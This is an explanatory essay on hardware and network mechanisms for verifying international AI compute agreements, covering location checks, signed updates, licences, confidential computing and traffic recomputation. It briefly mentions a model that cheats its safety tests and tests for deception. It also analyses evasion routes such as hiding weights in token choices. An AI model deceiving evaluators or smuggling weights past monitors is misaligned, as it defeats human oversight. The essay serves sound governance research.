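The verifier could get a smaller radius by assuming that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, say 100,000 km per second, because of indirect routes and slow equipment. It would then conclude that a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds was within 500 km. But light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so a smuggler with a direct line could keep the chip nearly 1,000 km away.

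*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes statistical methods that combine delays from several landmarks into a likely position. These methods have the same weakness if they rely on normal network speeds. The light-speed bounds are safer to combine because the chip must be inside every landmark's circle.

The owner needn't reveal the chip's exact position. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device could measure the delay itself and report only that it is in an allowed area, or hold back its reply until it barely passes the test.

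Location checks are cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100. NVIDIA has also developed its own optional software, which measures delays to NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

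The method has a serious gap, because a chip can't reply to a landmark while it is in a crate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit. To notice that those chips are missing, the verifier would need a list of all exported chips and a date by which each must report.

The check can still catch fraud that inspectors may miss. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. A replica can't sign a random number. But someone who extracts the real chip's key can sign the numbers at the approved site while the chip runs elsewhere.

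A missing reply may also have an innocent explanation, such as a hardware fault. *Near-Term Verification Methods* cites a study in which data-centre staff replaced about 0.45% of GPUs a year. At that rate, the owner of 20,000 chips could blame faults for about 90 missing chips a year. Based on the earlier round figure for an H100, 90 chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, nine times the computation used to train GPT-3. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also note that licences could help, because a missing chip stops working when its licence expires.

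American lawmakers are considering both approaches. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location verification for exported AI chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Act would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to check for an operating licence. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a similar step through mobile networks, because existing location schemes leave enforcement to exporters, regulators and inspectors.

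*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the device wherever it was. That might be true if the enclosure were perfect, but not if it still needs inspections.

### A declaration that chips ran no AI work

A weather service might want to show that its chips did no AI work last month, so that it can avoid the rules for AI developers. It could use compute accounting to show this without revealing its forecasts.

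The weak point is the definition of AI work. Many weather forecasters now use neural networks, so an honest forecasting service might fail the test. If the definition allows small networks, the device has to measure their size and make sure nobody combines them into a larger one. Unexplained capacity is also a problem, as it is for a training limit.

Small users could have an easier option. Petrie and colleagues suggest an owner could prove that its chips only ever worked in small groups with slow connections to the outside, and might then be exempt from describing its work at all. This would prove less but would avoid the argument about what counts as AI.

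### How the applications compare

Large training runs suit this hardware best because they leave a long record. That record could also help states share bad news credibly. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that tries to cheat its safety tests. If a state announced this without proof, its rivals might suspect a trick to slow them down, but signed records could show that the incident happened.

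Limits on deployment are harder to verify because a few chips may be enough to run a stolen model without its safeguards. The device can record which model answered a request, but not what the user does with the answer.

Simulations have no users to monitor and no model to protect, but they are more varied than AI training. Sensitive laboratories might also want to prove they used biological data only for ordinary analysis. Aarne and Petrie say such a proof would work only if the laboratory could also show that nobody took the data elsewhere to train a model.

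Military data centres could use the same devices as civilian ones while staying disconnected from outside networks and releasing only short signed statements. Using the devices in weapons is harder. If two states wanted to prove that their drones will not fire without human approval, either could stop providing proofs when a war begins. A device that enforces the rule would keep working, but the owner might replace it with an ordinary chip. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to prevent this, and how to let an enemy check the installation without learning too much about the drone.

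### What no general device can see

More computing power in the guarantee processor wouldn't solve every problem. Aarne and Petrie note that the chip may be unable to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. It also can't determine who benefits from a computation, since a company can run a job for an undisclosed customer. Some dangerous content is easier to recognise. For instance, the device could compare biological data with known pathogens, but this wouldn't reveal whether the user was designing a weapon or a vaccine.

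A developer could also split a large system into modules. Suppose it trains ten networks separately, each with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its own specialty, and sends each question to the most suitable one. Training the whole system takes 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each network is below the limit of 10²⁶ and no data passes between them during training, so the devices would correctly report ten permitted runs.

Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single network of the same total size. They suggest lowering the limit to account for these systems, and having regulators look for many similar training runs running at the same time. Both might help, but a lower limit also affects developers who aren't cheating.

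Once a developer exports a model's weights from the monitored chips, someone can also train the model further on ordinary chips or merge it with other models. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in computation would. On that estimate, states that wanted to keep the equivalent of a 10²⁷-FLOP model off unmonitored chips would allow exports only of models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is a judgement not based on experiments, so cautious states might agree to keep the strongest models on monitored chips permanently.

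A device also can't check whether a model is safe until people agree on a measurable definition of safety. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring developers to spend a minimum amount of computation on supervising each model. A device could check the amount of supervision but not its quality. They also suggest tests for deception or specific dangerous abilities. These tests, too, would have to work on models trained to pass them.

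Finally, the device can report only on chips fitted with it. Any census will miss some older chips, and people can buy gaming GPUs in shops. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming GPUs, because anyone who collected enough of them to train a leading model would be easy to notice. They accept that small stocks of chips will remain available for running models and training them further. They hope that whoever has the most computing power will also have the best defences against models trained on less. If a small model can do damage that better models can't prevent, verification hardware in data centres won't help much.

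### What the regimes have in common

The table lists the minimum each of the five regimes needs. All of them need a device that can prove its identity and protect its keys. A device built for a training limit could also support most of a no-AI declaration. Private tests and controlled deployment mainly need encryption and attestation. Location needs landmarks, which the other regimes don't need.

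| Capability | Training limit | Private test | Controlled deployment | Location | No AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed device identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical protection for keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record of the accelerator's work | Yes | The test only | The model and its safeguards | No | Yes |
| FLOP counts that follow a model between chips | Yes | No | No | No | No |
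| Account of all capacity | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Secret model inside the device | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Power to stop or withhold work | Only to enforce the limit | No | Yes, for that model | Only to enforce the location | Only to enforce a ban |
| Trusted landmarks | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| List of chips | All relevant chips | No | Approved devices | All exported chips | Chips in the declaration |

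## How are the checks changed after the chips are installed?

A device meant to serve several agreements needs new software after it leaves the factory. Suppose states cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and two years later lower the cap to 3 × 10²⁵. Every installed device has to apply the new number. But anyone who can change that number may be able to change other things, so the designers have to decide whose updates a device accepts. They also have to decide what it does when no update arrives.

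### Signing an update

Phones and laptops already accept firmware updates only with the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne propose the same method with several signers, so that no party can change the rules alone. This is usually called k-of-n approval, where n is the number of authorised signers and k is the number of signatures the device requires.

Suppose a device holds the public keys of five governments and requires three signatures:

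1. Each government that approves the update computes the file's hash and signs it.
2. The owner loads the file and the signatures onto the device.
3. The device computes the hash again from the file it received.
4. It ignores signatures from anyone not on its list and second signatures from the same government, and checks the rest against the public keys.
5. It installs the update if at least three signatures are valid.

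*Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar procedure and notes that the file can be sent by an insecure route, because the device would detect any change made on the way.

The device also has to reject old updates, even if they are genuine. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets owners hide training, and version 8 repairs it. Version 7 still has valid signatures, so an owner could try to reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version number in secure memory and refusing anything older, so the signers can't undo a bad update by going back to the previous version. They have to sign a new version with a higher number, and anyone who can block updates can block that repair too.

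Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for bigger changes. For example, three governments might be enough to move a FLOP limit within an agreed range, while a new program might need four. An update could also change the list of signers. Dalrymple wants this so that one government or a small group could start the system and later share control without making new hardware. Changes to the list should need the most signatures, and smaller updates must not be able to change the code that counts signatures. Otherwise, three governments could use a routine update to remove the other two.

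### Voluntary and forced updates

If the device only verifies claims, its owner can decide whether to install an update. A verifier that wants the checks in version 8 can ignore attestations from version 7. An owner that doesn't update loses only the ability to prove what the new version checks.

An enforced rule can't depend on owners choosing to install it, because an owner that dislikes the rule would not do so. Aarne and Petrie consider having owners attest to their current version, under threat of retaliation if they fall behind. But a state could wait until the others had updated, and for a while it would be the only one able to break the new rule.

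To prevent owners from ignoring updates indefinitely, Petrie and Aarne would make the device stop working unless it regularly receives an operating licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a licence could contain the chip's identity, an expiry date and a signature from a regulator or the other party to an agreement. Petrie and Aarne add a minimum software version. Suppose a device runs version 7 and its licence expires on 31 March. If the next licence requires version 8, the owner can ignore the update until 31 March, but after that the device won't work without it. Aarne and Petrie also describe a simpler arrangement in which each update contains its own expiry date.

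The device must be able to detect when a licence has run out. If it has a reliable clock, it can check an expiry date, and the licence can arrive through a one-way link or on a storage device carried into the building. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes counting operations instead. Thousands of small circuits throughout the chip would each produce a one-time number, and the authority would sign a licence for that number. The licence would give the circuit an allowance that falls by one with every operation. The one-time number stops the owner from reusing an old licence, but it has to reach the authority first, which is a problem for a data centre that lets no data out. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an owner could leave a chip idle to save up its allowance, then use it after the rules had changed.

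### How long should a licence last?

With a long licence, an owner can go on using the old rules for longer. In the worst case, the owner renews just before the signers approve a new rule. The 20,000 chips in the opening example could then perform the following amounts of computation before the rule took effect:

| Licence period | FLOP under the old rules |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
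| 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

If the new rule banned training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 90-day licence would leave enough time to finish one, but a 30-day licence would not.

Dalrymple wants governments to be able to change the rules about every ten minutes to respond to an AI emergency. If licences lasted only ten minutes, each device would need about 53,000 of them a year instead of four. Broadcasting them through one-way links would reduce the work, but every device would stop if the signing system failed for an hour. With 90-day licences that owners renew a week early, a failure of several days would do no harm. Ten-minute updates are useful only if the signers can decide that quickly, which several governments could probably do only if they had agreed on the emergency rules in advance.

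Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with updates that last about a month, because early firmware is likely to have bugs that need quick repairs. Later updates could last longer, or be shortened again if AI development sped up. Each update sets its own lifetime, so changing the length doesn't require changing the hardware.

### How many signatures?

If an update needs signatures from k of n signers, any k of them can impose it. Blocking it takes n − k + 1 signers, because if only n − k refuse, the remaining k can still approve it. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k as the number of votes that can block an update, which is one too few.) Raising k to make bad updates harder to impose therefore also makes good updates easier to block.

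Suppose there are five signers, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen. A thief needs k keys to forge an update. Suppose also that each signer independently refuses to sign a useful update 5% of the time:

| Signatures required | Signers who can block | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that refusals block an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
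| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

If a thief has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each of five keys, the chance of obtaining at least three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates the risk of a forged update, but nearly a quarter of useful updates then fail. Three signatures seem like a good compromise if accepting a forged update is as bad as blocking a useful one. If a forged update could disable every device in the world, four might be better.

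Independence is a generous assumption, however, because the five governments might keep their keys in the same type of security hardware. If there were a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed all five keys, the chance of a forged update would be about 1.1% with three signatures and 1% with five, so requiring five signatures instead of three would hardly help.

Governments also refuse for shared reasons. If three of the five belong to an alliance that always votes together, a three-signature rule lets the alliance pass or block anything. If all five always act together and refuse 5% of the time, updates fail 5% of the time however many signatures the device requires. Giving each state several representatives wouldn't solve this, because Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

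The number of required signers matters for licences too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence from any one of several governments could be enough, so a device would stop only if all of them refused. If every government had to sign, any one of them could stop the device, perhaps for its own political ends. A careful vote on updates offers little protection if a single party signs the licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats who holds the licence-signing key as a basic question of trust, because the holder is the governing authority.

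### When the signers disagree

If updates need unanimous approval, the signers will probably deadlock eventually. If five signers each refuse 5% of updates and there is a new update every three months, the chance of at least one blocked update in a year is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs must all approve a change. Each update lasts about three months, and a majority of the approvers can extend the current one if they can't all agree on a replacement. Without extensions, a failed negotiation would lock every device, so any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could gain even more by refusing, because that would shut down everyone else's chips but not its own.

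Letting a single approver grant an extension would prevent this but make cheating easier. If three approvers all signed a stricter version 8, one of them could secretly extend version 7 for its own data centres, and the devices there could not detect that version 8 existed. Requiring two of the three to sign an extension would stop one approver from cheating alone, but two could still threaten to let the update expire unless the third gave in.

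Aarne and Petrie suggest two ways to detect or prevent a secret extension. Devices could attest to their current version, although a state might run some of its chips elsewhere and claim they had been lost. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. If the approvers all used the same processor design, a single flaw could expose all their keys.

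Signing hardware of this kind might also help a government prove that it had *not* signed something. Petrie and Aarne say the government would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key, whereas it can prove that it did sign an update just by showing the signature.

States could also decide that they want a veto, since it means AI development needs the consent of every major party. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. A deadlock would then stop work on new models without shutting down the AI services people already depend on.

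Another option is to require a supermajority and give some states more votes than others. If a change needed 12 of 15 votes, a state would need four votes to block it alone. A state with fewer votes might face a rule that slowed the type of chip it mainly used, or pressure to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes, which would again give them a veto. States might still accept a supermajority if they were unsure which of them would end up in the minority. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

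The voting rule also affects how cautious the system is. If every approver must agree to a change, the one least worried about a risk can block new restrictions, which keeps permissive rules permissive. The most cautious approver could likewise keep the rules strict if they started that way.

### A minimum that does not expire

A baseline ruleset reduces the damage from a deadlock by letting the device continue a minimum of permitted computing when its licence or ruleset expires. In the RAND licensing scheme described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a GPU with an expired licence runs at 1% of normal performance. At that speed, the 20,000 chips in the opening example would need almost 16 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but two million chips would need 58 days. Petrie and Aarne point out that the level is hard to choose, because the rules become much less effective if it is too high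 and the baseline is practically useless to the owner if it is too low.

Petrie and colleagues suggest more selective baselines. A device in a small cluster with slow connections to the outside could allow any workload. A device could also allow workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a common simulation or a well-known model with its safeguards. If the authorities signed enough of them, most chips used for inference might never need a licence, and only developers of new models would apply for one. The power to sign workloads would need limits, because a state that could approve its own workloads could escape the international rules.

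Aarne and Petrie compare a baseline to a bill of rights. An owner on the baseline can continue without anyone's permission, so nobody can make that owner install a repair. If the baseline has a loophole, owners can keep using it for the life of the device. Better algorithms could also make a small cluster more dangerous than it was when the designers chose the limit. Major states would probably still refuse to accept a deadlock that indefinitely kept them from training new models. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very difficult to include in early devices but could perhaps come later.

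### Limiting what future updates can do

Dalrymple's original design would also have made some future rules impossible, especially any that allowed secret surveillance. The first ruleset would restrict all later ones, and the signers could add further restrictions that nobody could remove.

Petrie and colleagues later judged that this and other parts of the design would probably be infeasible at first. The device would need a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" (reporting to an outside authority). It would have to be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what each rule could do.

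It is hard to define forbidden updates in a way that covers indirect methods. Suppose the device rejects any update that sends the owner's data to a government. An update could instead require a new licence every week, and the government could issue licences only to owners who handed over their records. The device would accept this update because the software itself would send no data. If the device's only link carried data inward, no software could secretly send data out over it, but the government could still demand records in exchange for licences.

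The device would also need a layer of firmware that checks every update against the definitions. This layer has to be permanent because signers who could change it could remove the restrictions, but that makes its mistakes permanent too. It might accept a backdoor, which would give owners false confidence, or reject a harmless update, which could block useful rules until somebody replaces the hardware.

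Dalrymple bases his optimism about software security on HACMS, a project of the US military research agency DARPA. He argues that it showed between 2013 and 2017 that programmers can build systems with no exploitable software bugs by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He expects AI to make such proofs take much less work. They might make a permanent layer safer, but they show only that the layer meets its specification. If the specification's definition of a backdoor omits the weekly licence, a perfectly verified layer will still allow it.

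Even with a good definition, the people who control the rules might not want to limit their own future power. Petrie and colleagues concluded that having no forced updates was probably the best way to preserve the spirit of the original design. The devices would only verify claims, or perhaps also let owners make binding commitments.

Without forced updates, an enforcement device would be a ratchet whose rules could only become more permissive. Owners would install an update only if it gave them something they wanted, so nobody would need to define a backdoor in advance. But the first ruleset has to be strict for a ratchet to be useful. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a serious AI incident might persuade states to ban all workloads above a moderate number of FLOP on new devices, then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. The first devices might go to data centres that only run approved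 models, while research continued on older chips or paused.

A ratchet can't add a restriction when someone discovers a new danger, and it can't force owners to repair a flaw that lets them do more than the designers intended. Aarne and Petrie suggest a partial remedy, in which devices with newer firmware could send advanced models only to devices that can attest to a recent version. Owners could keep the old firmware, but they would have to update to get the new models.

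## What can be done with chips that already exist?

A complete flexHEG device is still a proposal, so a government that wanted to verify an AI agreement today would have to use the accelerators already in data centres, plus any equipment it could fit around them. It could build on the security features that chipmakers already sell. Or it could leave the accelerators unchanged, record the data that passes over their cables, and rerun a random sample of the work on other computers.

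Some of this technology is on sale, and some exists only on paper:

| Technology | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing on one accelerator | Product |
| Confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs | Product, new in 2026 |
| Software that reports a chip's location | Product |
| Open-source security processors | Published designs |
| Private tests of a model on confidential hardware | Pilot |
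| Network recording with recomputation | Pilot in development |
| Gateway that hashes all of a data centre's traffic | Design, partly simulated |
| Guarantee processor and accelerator in a secure enclosure | Proposal |

### From one chip to a rack

When Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025, NVIDIA was still planning to extend confidential computing to work spread over several GPUs. It has since done so with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it announced at the CES trade show in 2026. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the system encrypts traffic across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections that join them. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment (a protected area that outside software can't read) to cover a whole rack. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential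 computing, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-native performance" with encryption switched on. This is ambitious because Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes per second, four times as much as the H100's. By Petrie and Aarne's formula, an H100 would need about 14% of its computing power to encrypt that much data, so Rubin presumably relies on dedicated circuits. The performance claim is NVIDIA's own, and the AViD workshop still doubted in May 2026 that confidential computing was practical for large-scale training. Independent tests will be needed to show whether the new racks make it practical.

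A large training run also spans many racks. The 20,000 chips in the opening example would fill 278 racks of 72. A verifier would need a valid attestation from every rack, and proof that the racks exchanged data only with one another. NVIDIA is working on this. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists a June talk on NVIDIA's system for connecting several machines. The programme describes attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system as a challenge, even within one rack.

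### Proof that the owner can switch off

Confidential computing identifies the software that handles a workload, but that software must also keep signed records to show what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls these records workload certificates and notes that developers have already released a limited open-source version.

But if confidential computing is optional, the developer can turn it off, run a secret job and turn it on again. Every certificate the verifier receives would be genuine, but none would cover the secret job. To prevent this, chips would have to start only with software that always keeps records, and inspectors would have to be able to tell if anyone had disabled it.

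Existing chips are therefore better at proving what happened in one job than at proving that nothing else happened. Testing a model in private is a good use for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, has piloted such tests with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Existing chips are poorly suited to proving that a developer stayed within a training limit, because the proof has to cover all of the developer's chips all of the time.

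The verifier also has to trust the chipmaker. Researchers have published physical attacks that broke some attestation systems, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives reasons to expect that current confidential computing can be hacked too. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but removing a flaw in the silicon means replacing the chip. The same report estimates that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

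A domestic regulator that already trusts NVIDIA may accept these weaknesses, but they matter more in verification between states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published to invite criticism, argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

### Open designs and test sites

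Verification can rely partly on security hardware that anyone can examine. Each chip has a root of trust, the component that checks all the others but that none of them check. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that a root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware but also harder to repair, so designers should keep it small and simple. For secure boot, the root of trust only has to stop anyone from overwriting a public key, but for attestation it has to keep a private key secret, because anyone who learns that key can forge the chip's statements.

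OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for roots of trust. OpenTitan began as a design for a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that manufacturers can build into a larger processor. Either could provide some of the functions a guarantee processor needs, such as storing keys and signing messages, but neither would measure what an accelerator computes.

Publishing a design attracts people who can find its flaws, though it doesn't make the design secure. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* described a hardware security laboratory that does about 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their designers are more willing to make changes in response. The buyer of a finished chip still has to confirm that the factory followed the published design.

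Enclosures for whole accelerators are less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues list the company TamperSec's tamper-proof enclosures among the proposed solutions. The research programme IFP recommended would stop at a prototype that works in a realistic environment.

Two companies are building test systems around existing GPUs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking inference on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This arrangement is probably more informative, because a company testing its own product has a reason to choose easy attacks.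 Amodo's account gives no results from either project.

Location software is much further along, since NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool is already widely used. In a conference talk, NVIDIA presented the tool as an extension of the attestation methods it first built for confidential computing.

### Recording the traffic

The rival approach avoids most questions about what is inside the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself:

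- security features inside AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Taps and sensors can be fitted to existing chips, and the designers of these devices can put security ahead of speed. The verification layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

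Network recording would usually be used together with recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues build on the "digital perimeters" that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed for committing to a cluster's traffic. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to that report, says the report's technical and political assumptions were deliberately pessimistic to make its conclusions more robust.

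For a user's request and the model's answer, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway at the edge of the data centre works roughly like this:

1. The data centre removes the encryption that protected the request on the internet.
2. The gateway replaces parts of each packet's header, such as sequence numbers, where someone could hide a message.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
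4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
5. The model's answer passes through the gateway on its way out, which treats it in the same way.
6. The developer stores the original request and answer.
7. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer enters the matching data into a separate, secure cluster.
8. That cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and reports whether the answer was genuine.

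The replacement values in step 2 must be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them, since a side that did could use them to send its own messages. Each side therefore picks a secret number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the developer a copy of the signal, so the developer can confirm that the fibre carries only hashes.

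Step 7 is harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier would supply and secure the computers in the separate cluster, while the developer would control the room and everything that left it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

The verifier may also need the same type of chip as the developer to get the same results, and that chip could contain a backdoor planted by the rival. The verifier could instead ask the developer to adapt its code for chips the verifier trusts, but the results would match only approximately. It could also simulate the developer's chip in software. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead of simulation at around 10,000 times, which would make it practical only for tiny samples.

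### How many records to check

Random sampling makes recomputation affordable. Suppose a fraction f of the developer's records is false, and the verifier checks s records at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a true record, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance.

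The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more checks to catch the same percentage of false records. However, that percentage then hides ten times as much work. The developer in the opening example could perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If every record covers the same amount of computation, 1% of the records cover 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The verifier would need about 1,650 checks to have a 95% chance of catching false records that hide a single training run of GPT-3's size.

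If each record covered one second of one chip's work, repeating the work in 1,650 records would take less than half an hour on a single chip of the same speed, plus the time to load the data.

The formula assumes that the developer commits to its records before it can tell which ones the verifier will pick. Hashing the records ensures this if the verifier's choice is unpredictable. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, and 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one. The verifier would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

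A more serious assumption is that all the work leaves a record. The verifier samples records to check whether they are true, but a secret training run leaves no record to sample if its data never crosses a tapped cable. To detect such a run, the verifier would need other evidence, such as data from taps between the servers or an account of how the chips spent their time.

Finally, the formula ignores false alarms. If hardware faults or software bugs make an honest record fail one check in a thousand, then 300 checks of an honest developer have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. Treating every failure as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, but the checks would deter nobody if the verifier always accepted a bug as the explanation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests testing the system to learn which errors are normal, and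 agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations.

Like Shavit, the draft assumes that a cheating state wants to avoid getting caught, which favours the verifier because one detected lie can expose the whole scheme. But the state could build a copy of the verification system and practise against it in secret until an attack worked reliably.

### Making an AI model repeat itself

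Rounding is the most common cause of mismatches that don't involve cheating. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent the same request to a model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and received 80 different answers. The answers varied partly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the rounding.

*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often a different batch size changes a token. Across two Llama models and three sets of test questions, it changed between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens, counting only up to the point where the answers first diverged. At 0.5% per token, an honest answer of 300 tokens would match completely only about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰), so a verifier that required an exact match would reject most such answers.

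Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates such mismatches, but small deviations then take longer to detect. When a provider compressed the model's working memory instead of its weights, the verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect this. Giving more weight to rare, large deviations helped the method detect small changes even when honest results came from several types of GPU.

Removing the variation altogether may be better. Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have recently adopted this approach. *LLM-42* proposes instead that the server generate text at full speed, then replay it in a batch of fixed size before showing it to the user. If the replay gives a different token, the server corrects the text. Both approaches exist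 because users want repeatable results for their own purposes, so verifiers may get much of what they need without paying for it.

Cankaya and colleagues add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a large production model's computations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. But a verifier can repeat them exactly only if it uses the same type of chip, software and settings as the developer.

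### Smuggling a model out in its answers

Any tolerance for honest errors also gives the developer room to hide information. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model in a monitored data centre and wants to get the weights out. It can't send the file through the gateway without leaving a hash that it would have to explain. But at some points in a permitted answer, the verifier would accept either of two tokens. The developer can choose between them to send a secret bit to an accomplice posing as a customer.

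Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token even after the verifier's checks. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that speed, stealing a one-terabyte model would take a little over two days. This worst case assumes that every GPU works at full capacity and the developer controls every answer. If the developer could manipulate only 1% of the answers, the theft would take over seven months. If the verifier could repeat the computation exactly, it would accept only one token at each point, which would close the channel.

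Other channels carry much less data. For example, the developer could fake hardware faults and send a signal through when each answer breaks off. At a normal rate of about 96 faults a day and 13 bits per fault, this would carry about 1,250 bits a day, enough for a short message but too little to steal a model.

The gateway also doesn't limit what outsiders can send in, because users' requests are too varied to control. It works only if data has no other way out, so guards and sensors would have to detect radio transmitters, signals sent through the power lines and people carrying storage devices.

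### Choosing between the routes

| | Guarantee processor and enclosure | Recording and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Years if built into chips, less for a retrofit | Possibly months, but untested at full scale |
| Range of claims | Whatever the receipts cover | Whatever the stored data covers |
| Privacy | The device can report a short answer and discard details | The developer must keep full records for later checks |
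| Trust | Both sides must trust the processor and its casing | No shared chip, but constant physical monitoring |
| Enforcement | Can block forbidden work | Can only provide evidence |

The strongest argument for recording is that it could be deployed quickly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a system that states could install in weeks or months, using parts already on the market, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

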